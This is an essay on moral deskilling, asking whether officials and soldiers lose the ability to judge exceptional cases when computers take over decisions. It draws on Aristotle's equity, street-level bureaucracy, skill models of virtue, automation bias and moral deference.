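# Moral deskilling: whether people lose the ability to judge exceptional cases when machines decide

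## Discretion, exceptional cases and what is handed to the machine

Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to see what is morally special about a case and act on it. The idea comes from the debate about automation, though the word "deskilling" is older and comes from the sociology of work. Computers now settle tax returns, benefit claims and traffic fines that officials once settled one at a time, and navies have guns that can fire on incoming missiles without a human order for each shot. Critics worry that people who stop making such decisions will lose the ability to make them, and will then be unable to correct the machine or take over from it. To test this worry, we first need to know what officials and soldiers did before the machines came and how much of it they still do.

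### When the rule gives the wrong answer

Suppose a benefits officer applies a rule that claimants lose their payment if they do not return a form within thirty days. One claimant returns it on day forty because she spent most of the month in hospital after an emergency operation. The rule clearly requires the officer to stop her payment, but most people would call that wrong. The deadline exists to keep records current and to stop people ignoring their post, and stopping her payment serves neither purpose.

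Her case is exceptional because following the usual rule or recommendation would be wrong, owing to a feature the rule does not take into account. Exceptional cases can still be common. In a large agency, hospital stays presumably conflict with deadlines every week.

To help her, the officer needs discretion, which is the authority to choose between outcomes when the rules leave a case open or allow a departure. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, reviews what lawyers and social scientists have meant by the word, and takes from the legal scholar Keith Hawkins the point that officials may be formally granted discretion or may simply assume it. If the regulations let officers accept late forms for "good cause", this officer has a formal grant. If they do not, and the officer quietly enters an earlier date of receipt, she has assumed it. Hupe also separates a legal view, which treats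 discretion as delegated authority, from a sociological one, which looks at the worker's capacity to judge the situation. An officer may have the authority to waive the deadline but be unable to recognise the claimant who deserves it, or the reverse. Automation takes away authority directly, and the question raised by moral deskilling is whether it also erodes the capacity to judge.

The classic analysis of cases like the hospital one is in Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written about 2,300 years ago. Aristotle asks how equity can deserve praise when it departs from the law, which is supposed to be just. He answers that all law is universal, but about some matters no universal statement is correct. Lawmakers therefore write down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the nature of practical affairs, not to the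 law or the lawmaker. When the general wording does not fit a case, he thinks it is right to fill the gap with "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Equity is this correction of law where its generality makes it fail. It is a kind of justice, and in those cases it is better than legal justice. Aristotle compares it to the lead rule that builders used on Lesbos, a soft measuring strip that bends to the shape of the stone.

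This gives the officer more to go on than kindness. She has to ask what the drafters of the deadline would have written if they had thought of emergency surgery, and that question does not help a claimant who was on holiday. It also explains why better drafting does not solve the problem. The drafters can add a hospital clause, but it will not cover a man who filed late because he was nursing his dying father at home. It will also excuse a patient who had a laptop and three idle weeks in which to file.

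Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, apply the argument to software. Designers of a decision tool work in advance and for the general case, using whatever data they thought necessary at the time. Its users have met the borderline cases and know what happened when they tried different responses. The researchers call this knowledge practical wisdom, after Aristotle's *phronesis*, excellence in deliberating about what to do in particular circumstances, and they hold that neither rules nor statistics can capture it. Their argument does not fully support that last claim, since a system trained on many thousands of late forms, with the reasons attached, might handle the next one well. The researchers establish only that no tool can respond to a fact its inputs leave out, and that someone has to choose those inputs before the cases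 arrive.

### A lawful target

The rule in the hospital case demands the wrong thing, but a rule can also merely permit it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology, described such a case in a talk, the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). Early in the war in Afghanistan, his sniper team was watching for Taliban fighters from a mountaintop near the Pakistani border. At sunrise the team saw that it was badly hidden. A girl of five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around the position, looking at the soldiers. They later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio, and that she had been reporting on them. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards, and the team had to leave after a gunfight.

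According to Scharre, the laws of war allowed the team to shoot the girl. Those laws set no minimum age for a combatant, and she was taking part in hostilities by scouting for the enemy. The team later discussed what to do if a civilian found them again, including detaining the person and searching for a radio. Nobody brought up shooting the girl. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) quotes the version in Scharre's book: "We all knew it would have been wrong without needing to say it."

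This is one man's recollection, told many years later. As he tells it, the soldiers never considered shooting the girl. Bellenguez and colleagues divide a decision into framing the problem, generating the options and choosing among them, and any of these can be human, automated or mixed. What the soldiers saw in the girl affected the second stage, where it kept shooting her from becoming an option. If a targeting system had generated the options, "engage" would presumably have been among them, and the soldiers would have had to decide whether to shoot.

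Scharre concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her. This goes too far, because the laws of war permit attacks on combatants but do not require them. A compliant machine could have killed her or held its fire, depending on whether its designers had programmed it to attack every target the law allows.

### From the counter to the system designer

Most discretion is less dramatic, and fairly junior public employees exercise much of it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Lipsky (1980) called them street-level bureaucrats: public workers who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or sanctions, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court staff. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the ways they find to cope with pressure effectively become the policy of the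 state. For example, a legislature can pass a deadline, but whether it is enforced against people in hospital depends on how these workers handle their cases.

In Lipsky's account, street-level workers are trained to respond to the individual, but their caseloads force them to process people in bulk. At best they find decent ways of doing so, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Even so, he thought society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to machines and programmed formats.

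*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers took over decisions from the officials who awarded Dutch student grants. These officials once had enormous leeway. They knew most of their students and sometimes rang them up to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department, seeing a student arrive by car, decided that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they were pressing a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff mainly typed in forms, and the computer decided without them. From about 1996 students increasingly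 entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In the last stage, discretion moves to the system designers, legal staff and programmers, who decide what a vague term in the statute will mean in the code. These are real choices, and an administrative court rejected one of them, the way the student-grant software had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. But designers make each choice once for everybody, without ever meeting individuals like the woman from the hospital.

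Researchers disagree about how widely this account applies. It was limited to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and left out teaching, nursing and policing. In the parallel debate about social work, *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (Evans and Harris, 2004) calls the death of discretion exaggerated in its title. *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), a Harvard paper, calls the worry about shrinking discretion "understandable but imprecise" and points to tools that guide an employee's judgment in difficult circumstances. By contrast, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) argue in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* that advances in AI are accelerating the move away from street-level officials. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) note in *Automated Discretion* that even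 in automated agencies, staff working in legally complex areas can still shape an outcome through the information they enter, as the benefits officer does when she enters an earlier date.

The same researchers say that automation sped up the agencies' decisions, reduced paperwork and stopped individual officials' prejudices from affecting benefits, so that a woman no longer loses part of her grant because she can sew.

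### Four ways of handing over a decision

"The machine decides" can describe arrangements that leave people with very different jobs. Judgment can be split into four parts: noticing the feature that matters, weighing it against the reasons for the rule, deciding, and answering for the result. The table shows which parts the person keeps under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Noticing | Weighing | Deciding | Answering for the result |
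|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides alone | None, unless the citizen objects | None, unless the citizen objects | None, unless the citizen objects | The agency answers; no official handled the case |
| The machine recommends and a person signs | Possible, if the person looks past the screen | Possible, but easy to skip | Yes, formally | Yes, in full |
| The machine settles routine cases and refers the rest | Only in referred cases | Only in referred cases | Only in referred cases | Only in referred cases |
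| The machine acts while a person monitors | Only what the display shows, in the time available | Little or none | Only whether to intervene | Yes, often for events too fast to judge |

Dutch speeding fines are a clear example of a machine deciding alone. Until 1990, as Bovens and Zouridis describe it, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could review the whole case afresh. Under the system that replaced this, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out the fine. The new law also removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing. Drivers can still appeal to the prosecutor, who is then the first person to consider the case, but few do. It is now up to citizens to notice that their case needs a person's attention. This works badly for the claimant in hospital, since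 whatever kept her from returning the form will also keep her from objecting.

In the early 1980s, student-grant officials formally assessed every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's recommendation. The benefits officer is in a similar position when her screen reads "deadline missed, stop payment" and she can accept or reject it. The letter from the hospital may be in the file, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to open it. She remains fully responsible for the decision, though she may do very little of the judging. Bovens and Zouridis report a Dutch study of expert systems by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that legal quality rose strongly where the software fully supported the decision. Most errors occurred where its support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suspect that partial automation,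 with a person at a screen, may be worse than either full automation or none.

Letting machines settle routine cases and refer the rest to people seems a sensible compromise, and it leaves people a good deal of work. Zouridis and colleagues report that in 2014 a computer made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit, and that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens submit each year. That still leaves roughly a million returns for which officials notice what matters, weigh it and decide, as they did before.

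The difficulty is in how cases get referred to officials. The child benefit system referred a case if it looked like a fraud risk, or if it had an international element and the database lacked the necessary information. The tax system used fraud-risk rules. Neither test covers hardship. These agencies call a case easy when its facts fall straightforwardly under the rules. The hospital case is very easy by that standard, because it only requires subtracting one date from another, so the computer would stop the woman's money without referring her case to an officer.

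The standard examples of machines that act while a person monitors them are weapons. Scharre describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles. People usually decide when it fires, but because an attack could come too fast for them, it also has an automatic mode that shoots at anything matching certain speeds, altitudes and radar signatures. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have similar modes, and by his count in 2018 at least thirty countries used systems of this type. The crew makes one decision when it switches the mode on. After that, it can stop the gun if it sees something wrong in time, but it does not weigh each shot. A welfare office could work the same way, with software that stops payments at midnight on the thirtieth day while an officer watches a dashboard. She could reverse the decision, but she would have to pick out the hospital case from a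 column of identical entries.

Under all four arrangements, somebody still has to answer for the result. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot be responsible because it is neither autonomous nor conscious in the sense that responsibility requires. The duty falls on the people who design the tool and the people who use it, but each group can leave a difficult case to the other. For example, the programmer may assume that an officer will notice the woman in hospital, while the officer assumes that the programmer allowed for her.

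## Whether moral judgment is a skill that needs practice

People who worry about moral deskilling assume that moral judgment is more like playing an instrument than knowing a fact. People learn an instrument by playing it, and they play less well after a long break. Philosophers have defended versions of this comparison since Aristotle. If moral judgment consisted of knowing facts, officials could hand over their decisions and lose very little. A benefits officer who knows that nobody can fill in forms during an emergency operation will still know it after ten years of accepting a computer's decisions. The comparison's most serious weakness is that officials seldom find out whether they judged well.

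### From following rules to recognising cases

In *Virtue as a Skill*, the philosopher Matt Stichter quotes Aristotle's classic statement, from Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that "we become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre". Aristotle adds that, in the same way, people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave ones. Russell (2023) points out that Aristotle saw acquiring a virtue as an ordinary case of getting better through practice and training.

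Learning moral judgment takes more than repetition. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, uses honesty as an example. A beginner copies someone who is already honest. With practice, she comes to see for herself what honesty is, and learns whom to tell the truth to, when, how and how much of it. Julia Annas (2023), who has done much to revive the comparison, likens this to learning a practical skill. In other work that Stichter cites, Annas describes learners progressing from mechanically following a rule or a model to an understanding that responds to the particular situation. She adds that the learner must want to improve, and that someone with the skill must be able to explain her decisions.

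Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages by which people move from following rules to understanding, which Rousse and Scapini (2026) set out in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*. A benefits officer might go through them like this. As a novice, she applies explicit rules to facts that anyone could recognise. The form was due on day thirty and came on day forty, so the payment stops. As an advanced beginner, she has seen enough files to notice patterns that the rules do not mention, such as the claimant who is punctual for years and then goes silent. Once competent, she chooses a way of looking at the file, perhaps by asking why the form is late, and can ignore the pages that don't bear on it. She also starts to care how the case turns out. At the proficient stage, she sees the file this way without having to choose, though she still has to work out what to do. As an expert, she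 sees the hospital letter and reaches for the waiver form without deliberating.

Many researchers doubt the last stage. The expertise researcher Fernand Gobet objects that the Dreyfuses badly underestimate how much experts analyse and search. Psychologists who study deliberate practice, meaning effortful training aimed at particular weaknesses, also think that expertise takes more than smooth intuition. Rousse and Scapini reply that in the Dreyfus model, experts do return to effortful work when they want to keep learning. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* takes a middle position, that the best experts rely on intuition when they can and deliberate when they have to. This suits exceptional cases better than pure intuition does, because a good officer would quickly sense that a file is odd but take longer to decide what to do about it.

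People also disagree about whether a skilled person must be able to explain herself, as Annas requires. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses surely had a skill even before they could explain it. But an officer who cannot say what troubles her about a file will find it hard to defend a waiver to her supervisor, even when she is right.

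### Which abilities could fade

Vallor counts practical moral knowledge as moral skill, and thinks this skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. A virtuous person also acts on the knowledge reliably and out of concern for what is good. In a later paper, which Hovd quotes, Vallor calls moral skill a "scaffold or stable grafting site" on which virtue may or may not develop.

Hovd objects that this reads too much into Aristotle, who lists what a virtuous act requires but does not say that a separate layer of skills underlies virtue. The objection seems fair as a reading of the text but, as Hovd accepts, it does little to weaken the worry about deskilling. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues, like skills, through habituation, so a lack of practice is no less of a problem.

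It is more useful to ask which abilities a person would lose. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez, whose work Stichter draws on, divides moral expertise into perceiving, being motivated, reasoning and acting, and subdivides these into 84 skills. Some of the four broad abilities look easier to lose than others.

Noticing seems to be the part of moral judgment most exposed to deskilling. Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that paying attention well is itself a moral skill, since people can do it better or worse, improve with practice and come to depend on their tools. An expert bicycle mechanic sees worn gear teeth that will make the chain skip, while a novice sees interlocking bits of metal. If tools shape attention, an officer who works for years at a screen that displays only dates will get used to looking at dates. She will also have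 trouble detecting the change in herself, because she won't be aware of what she has stopped noticing.

The ability to deliberate may last better, because people practise it outside work. The officer still has to weigh promises against emergencies with her children and her friends. How much this would help her at the office is disputed. In *Practical structure and moral skill*, Joshua Shepherd argues that moral skill is mostly local, because different settings raise different considerations and people learn to respond to the ones they meet often. He thinks a morally skilled professor would start nearly from scratch on a battlefield. Hovd thinks a moderately virtuous person brings a good deal of skill to a new situation. Even if Hovd is right, the officer also relies on knowledge of her own office, such as which excuses tend to be false and what happens to claimants after a refusal, and that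 knowledge could go out of date.

Motivation is harder to classify. An officer who stops caring about claimants has changed what she values, and calling this a loss of skill uses the word too loosely. But Stichter points out that people keep up a demanding skill only if they are committed to it, so her indifference could still cause her to lose skill.

Acting on a judgment also takes skill. The officer has to word a waiver so that it passes an audit, and hold to her view when her supervisor is impatient. According to Stichter, the philosopher Robert Roberts argues that people can be more or less skilled at managing their impulses and emotions. An officer who has not overruled anything for years might find it surprisingly hard to start again.

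The claim that moral judgment needs practice is an inference from other skills. Stichter cites research on ageing experts, which found that keeping expertise takes the same kind of deliberate effort as acquiring it. Those findings concern people near the top of their field, and ordinary competence may well last longer without practice. On moral skill itself, *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual and narrative reviews, with little direct measurement of whether anyone's moral abilities had declined.

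### Learning it from books

Moral judgment may not need this kind of practice. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Shepherd quotes, wrote in 1788 that "the path of duty is a plain path". Reid thought that everyone of common understanding could find it, that intricate cases are rare, and that learned people have no great advantage in them. Shepherd answers that people regularly fail morally with their children and partners, or when they are tired, and have trouble working out what is right in unfamiliar situations. He grants that most adults are morally competent, but skill would also require succeeding often in difficult cases.

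Reid has a point about the woman in hospital. Anyone who hears the facts can see, without training, that the officer should not stop her payment. It is harder to find the relevant fact in the file, or to suspect that the file leaves something out. This suggests that practice matters more for noticing exceptional cases than for judging them once someone has pointed them out.

*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal from Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University, considers whether people could acquire skill in moral judgment purely intellectually. The researchers expect to answer that judgment requires sensitivity to morally relevant features, which people are unlikely to have without a lot of relevant experience. That seems plausible, but the experience need not come from deciding cases. The officer might have spent a month in hospital herself,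 or looked after someone who did, and either would make her more alert to the claimant's situation than several years of stamping forms.

Instruction can also pass on what other people learned from experience. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers worked out which cues experienced neonatal nurses were using and built a teaching programme around them, which taught nurses new to the unit the early signs of infection. An agency could build a similar programme from its best officers' old cases. It would need to do so while it still had officers who had learned from live cases, since the cues in the nurses' programme came from experienced nurses.

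People could also practise on invented cases. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes structured activities, inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions, in which people who oversee algorithms discuss a concrete scenario together. Vallor is sceptical of such substitutes, at least for soldiers. In the later paper she says that soldiers cannot acquire virtues in a classroom or even a simulator, because only war has unstable situations and lifelong consequences. But according to Kahneman and Klein, fire commanders built their expertise from both real and virtual experience. The main limitation of scenarios is probably that the writer decides which facts to include, so participants practise weighing a hospital stay against a deadline but get much less practice in discovering that there was a hospital stay.

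### Having the skill and not using it

Almost all ancient philosophers compared virtue to skill (Dougherty, *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, 2020), but they relied on the comparison to differing degrees. Aristotle was one of the more cautious, and according to Stichter's *Ethical Expertise* (2007), Annas thinks he rejected the model of virtue as a skill.

Aristotle distinguished virtue from craft partly because a craft aims at a product with a value of its own, whereas the value of virtuous activity lies in the activity. A good cup of coffee is good however someone made it. Stichter thinks this contrast holds only for some skills and borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. We value a ballerina's performance partly because it comes from her skill, and would value it less if she had made the same movements by accident. So virtue could still resemble the performing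 arts, even if it does not resemble a craft like carpentry.

A second difference matters more for officials. Aristotle required a virtuous person to choose virtuous acts for their own sake and from a firm and unchangeable character, and nobody requires this of a builder. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Stichter discusses, points out that a half-hearted attempt at kindness counts against someone's kindness, while a half-hearted game of tennis doesn't show that she plays badly. He adds that the game might still count against her as a tennis player, because good players are committed to the game, and Stichter uses this point to defend the comparison with skill. This does not fully remove the difference, because the aim in tennis or chess is fixed, while a virtuous person, as Stichter concedes, also needs to know which aims are worth having. An officer who only wants to save the agency money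 could use her sharp eye for detail to find more grounds for refusing people.

These are good reasons to doubt that virtue is nothing but a skill. But to worry about moral deskilling, one only has to think that acting well requires some skill, and Aristotle's distinction leaves room for that. People can also judge a case well and still act badly, which from outside looks the same as lacking skill. Suppose an officer in a newly automated office reads the letter from the hospital, understands it and stops the payment anyway, because her manager counts how many cases she closes. Her skill is intact, so more practice would not help her, though a different manager might. It would be a mistake to count her decision as evidence of deskilling.

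### When nobody tells the officer she was wrong

When Kahneman and Klein started working together, they expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads to see if it would work, and then acted on it, with good results. Kahneman had begun his career in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching field tests and interviewing the candidates, he felt that he knew each of them and could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate, an effect he called the illusion of validity.

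The two of them agreed that an intuitive judgment deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough to contain regularities, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn them. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler make the second condition more exact in *Expertise in Decision Making*, where they say that experience produces expertise when it comes with immediate and accurate feedback, and only if the task is predictable.

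Exceptional cases meet the first condition some of the time. Hospital stays conflict with deadlines often enough for a benefits officer to learn the signs, but she may see only one man in her career who filed late because he was nursing his dying father. The second condition is a bigger problem. Collins, in *Expertise*, observes that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. The benefits officer is worse off in one respect, because she is more likely to learn about one kind of mistake than the other. A claimant she wrongly refuses may appeal, but if she shows mercy to someone who made up a story, she will probably never hear about it. After twenty years she may believe that she has a good eye for honest people because she never found out which claimants had deceived her.

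Kahneman and Klein also report results that give reason to doubt the judgment of experienced officials. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, and on new cases the formula nearly always did better than the clinician it was based on. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency, because people often reach different conclusions when they see the same information twice. An officer who decides by feel would presumably also excuse one late form and refuse another just like it.

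These studies measured predictions, which later events showed to be right or wrong, but no event can show that a claimant deserved mercy. In the hospital case, it is possible to check whether the woman was in hospital and whether she could have asked someone to post the form. Whether her illness is a good enough excuse can't be checked in the same way. Schuster argues in *The Skill Model* (2023) that ordinary skills can serve as a model for virtue only if moral performance, too, is subject to standards independent of the person acting. Careful reflection alone does not supply such a standard. As *The independence of medical ethics* notes, an intuition is not enlightened merely because it survives some reflection, especially since people are good at reasoning their way to conclusions they already wanted.

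Officials do get some feedback, but its sources have different faults. An appeal tribunal that overturns a refusal can explain what the officer overlooked. This is probably the most informative feedback, but it arrives months late and covers only the claimants who complain. Colleagues give feedback sooner. Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers can identify experts by asking their peers, provided there is evidence that the peers' consensus reflects real success. Without that evidence, a whole office can agree on a mistake. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller student grants because they could sew presumably heard few objections from their colleagues. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, the philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues more generally that social feedback teaches people which considerations their society accepts, and that those may not be the ones that matter.

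Meeting the claimant gives an officer even quicker feedback. Schuster and Lazar describe how adults learn to behave respectfully towards a person in a wheelchair, partly from explicit instruction and partly from seeing whether people look appreciative or irritated. An officer who meets the woman can ask where she was last month and get an immediate answer. The woman's reaction to the decision is less instructive, because undeserving claimants are grateful too, and those rightly refused are often angry. Meetings therefore teach the officer more about what to ask than about how to weigh the answers.

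Shepherd concludes from the shortage of feedback that people cannot become morally excellent across the whole of life. They can acquire moral skill in particular settings, where situations repeat and feedback is clearer, but even there that skill is precarious. Shepherd reports Stichter's answer that moral education should aim at competence, because people get clearer feedback on plainly immoral actions than on subtle ones, and asks why anyone should then speak of skill. That is a good question for someone who thinks of virtue as a kind of expertise. But the case of the woman in hospital doesn't take expertise, because stopping her payment is a plain mistake that an officer could learn to avoid after making it once and losing the appeal.

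### The least that has to be true

The worry about moral deskilling therefore depends on only a small part of what these philosophers defend. In some kinds of work, deciding cases must make people better than they would otherwise be at noticing morally important features that the rules leave out, or at judging what those features call for. People must also lose some of this advantage when they stop deciding cases. Both could be true even if virtue is not a skill, experts do not deliberate, no one could be morally skilled in every part of life, and officials are not very good judges.

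The claim that moral judgment is a skill that needs practice could be false in two ways. Officers who have handled late forms for ten years might pick out the hospital case no more often than recruits who have only read the training manual. Or they might pick it out more often, and still do so after another ten years of pressing the button.

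## What moral deskilling is and what it is often confused with

A benefits officer who has accepted a computer's decisions for ten years and no longer makes exceptions may have lost the ability to recognise when one is needed. She may instead have lost the authority or the courage to make one. Writers on automation use "deskilling" for several of these changes, partly because the original idea combined a loss of power with a loss of ability.

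### From factory work to moral judgment

Sociologists took the idea of deskilling from *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith. He argued that employers break skilled work into simple tasks so that they can hire cheaper workers, replace them easily and control how the work is done. Machines help with this, but employers can do it without them. In the pin factory that Adam Smith described in 1776, one man drew out the wire, another straightened it and a third cut it. In a 1975 talk, Braverman said the same was happening in offices, where managers were beginning to move secretaries away from executives and into separate units to work from recordings.

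According to Hovd, Braverman meant a loss of control more than a loss of ability, since craftsmen's knowledge passed to managers and engineers. That fits Braverman's main complaint, but he also wrote that workers' skill falls "in an absolute sense", because they lose craft abilities and gain nothing adequate in return. He did not think the process was uniform, either. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) argues that many readers have reduced the book to the claim that capitalism forces workers into ever simpler jobs, a claim Braverman himself considered too simple.

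The Dutch student-grant officials lost control in Braverman's sense when programmers began to decide what the rules meant. Whether they also became worse at judging a student's circumstances is a separate question. Vallor took up this question of lost skill when she brought the idea of deskilling into ethics. She writes that academics were using the concept less by 2013, because computers seemed to free as many office workers from filing and copying as they deprived of skilled work. She says deskilling matters because workers may lose income, independence and power, and because people may regret the loss of the skill itself, as many regret the decline of handicrafts even though factories supply the goods. Vallor thinks moral skill is far more valuable in itself than any craft.

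Vallor also explains why sociologists had seldom discussed moral deskilling. They tend to avoid ethical judgments, and they remember false alarms, such as the worry in the 1920s that the telephone would isolate people and ruin their ability to deal with one another. She accepts that whether a given technology deskills anyone is an empirical question. She adds that an army could produce the same loss without machines, by training its officers to follow legalistic templates and decision trees instead of thinking cases through.

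### A definition for one person and for an occupation

Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, also defines moral deskilling by lack of practice, but testing for it requires a stricter definition. A person has undergone moral deskilling if she was once skilled at noticing what matters morally in a case or at judging what it calls for, is now worse at it when working unaided, and became worse because a machine or procedure took over the cases that used to keep her in practice.

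Hovd's example of a trumpeter helps show what this definition leaves out. A trumpeter who stops practising loses the skill. Someone who never trained had no skill to lose, and someone with an injured lung lost it for another reason. A good player who sounds worse in the thin air at high altitude still has it. Hovd would also speak of deskilling when the surroundings change so much that an old skill no longer works, as would happen to a cross-country skier from the 1970s in a race today. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes something similar in medicine. A doctor may know a disease thoroughly and still be at a loss once researchers have split it into molecular subtypes that need different treatments.

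The same thing could happen in the benefits office if claimants stopped sending in forms and their employers sent monthly data instead. An officer who was good at spotting odd letters would have few letters to read. Her skill would be less useful but no weaker, so on the stricter definition she would not be deskilled.

An occupation undergoes moral deskilling when its members as a group become worse at judging exceptional cases unaided, because a machine or procedure took over the cases on which they would have learned or practised. This can happen without any individual getting worse, as when experienced officers retire with their skill intact and their replacements never acquire it. One officer can also lose the skill while her agency still has plenty of colleagues who could take over from her.

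Averages can hide such a loss. Braverman made this point against the common claim that mechanisation was raising workers' average skill. Suppose ten officers each caught five out of ten exceptional cases before automation. Afterwards, five of them specialise in difficult files and catch nine out of ten, while the other five watch the routine queue and catch two. The average rises from 5 to 5.5. If files went to whoever was free, claimants would be slightly better off. But if the specialists see only the files that their colleagues pass on, the woman in hospital depends on people who would miss eight out of ten cases like hers.

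### Newcomers who never learn

Medical researchers use the term "never-skilling" when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because machines do the work that used to teach it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, reserves "deskilling" for people who already have the ability. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), never-skilling is a more basic concern than deskilling for younger clinicians. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) describes how it could happen when trainees receive a finished diagnosis. They skip the work of reaching one themselves, and may never form a sound mental picture of the diseases they treat.

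In the benefits office, a refresher course might be enough for an officer who has become rusty, but a recruit who has only ever pressed the button would have to learn the job from the beginning. An agency can compare the experienced officer's work with her own earlier work, but it can only compare the recruit's work with that of earlier recruits after the same length of service.

Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which people absorb a machine's errors into their own reasoning. If the software wrongly treated every change of address as a sign of fraud, an officer might keep suspecting people who move house, even long after the agency had replaced the software. Her judgement would have worsened from practising the wrong thing rather than from practising too little.

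### Trusting the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Humanising Machine Intelligence, citing a 1997 paper by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, reports that people tend to defer to automated systems. Greengrass describes two forms. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission when wrong advice displaces their own correct judgment. The officer makes an error of omission if she leaves the file closed because the screen shows no warning. She makes an error of commission if she has read the letter from the hospital and is about to waive the deadline, but then sees "stop payment" and follows it because she assumes the computer has information she lacks.

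An expert could make either mistake on her first day with a new system, before her skill has had time to fade. Turning the system off therefore helps to tell bias from deskilling, because an expert who was only biased will judge as well as she did before, while one who has lost skill will judge worse without the machine to make up for it.

Vallor distinguishes moral deskilling from automation bias when discussing software that launches counterattacks against hackers. Even with automation bias set aside, she asks how a human supervisor could become qualified to overrule the software in a profession where people no longer make such decisions. Germenis, by contrast, reports that some accounts treat biased judgment as a form of deskilling. This wider usage is understandable, since years of accepting a machine's decisions unchecked might well cause a loss of skill. However, it makes choosing a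 remedy harder, because a better screen might cure the bias but would not make up for the practice people had missed.

### Taking a moral answer on trust

Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because someone or something else made it, without understanding the reasons for it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) contrasts it with weighing the reasons an adviser gives. If a friend tells you not to buy a mountain bike and you follow her advice because you trust her, you have deferred. If she reminds you that you only want to cycle five flat miles to work, you can see for yourself that she is right, even if you think she knows nothing about bicycles. People often partly defer and partly weigh the reasons.

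Philosophers find deference more troubling on moral questions than on others. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Few people mind relying on a phone to find a restaurant, but asking one whether to keep a promise seems odd, even if the answer is correct.

One explanation of the oddity, from Hills (2013) in *Moral Testimony*, is that a person who defers gains knowledge but lacks understanding. On her account, understanding why something is right means having a set of abilities. A person with understanding can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw conclusions from reasons, and identify the reasons for a conclusion, both in the case at hand and in new cases that resemble it. Suppose a supervisor tells the officer, with no explanation, that it is right to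 accept a late form from someone who was in hospital. The officer now knows what to do in hospital cases, but if she understood why, she could also work out what to do about the man who was nursing his dying father. Hills adds that people acquire these abilities by practising them, and usually cannot acquire them just by being told the answer.

Howell thinks the problem with moral deference is one of character. As Hills summarises his view, a person who defers may do nothing wrong, but her belief may be isolated from her feelings and her other beliefs. She may know that she should help but feel no inclination to do it, or be unable to connect this belief with her other moral beliefs. She may also have deferred because she lacked the right feelings. Landes and colleagues list both Howell and the philosopher Roger Crisp among those who regard deference as unvirtuous. Hills replies that moral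 intuitions can be just as isolated, since someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care much. She also thinks that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards a better-connected set of beliefs.

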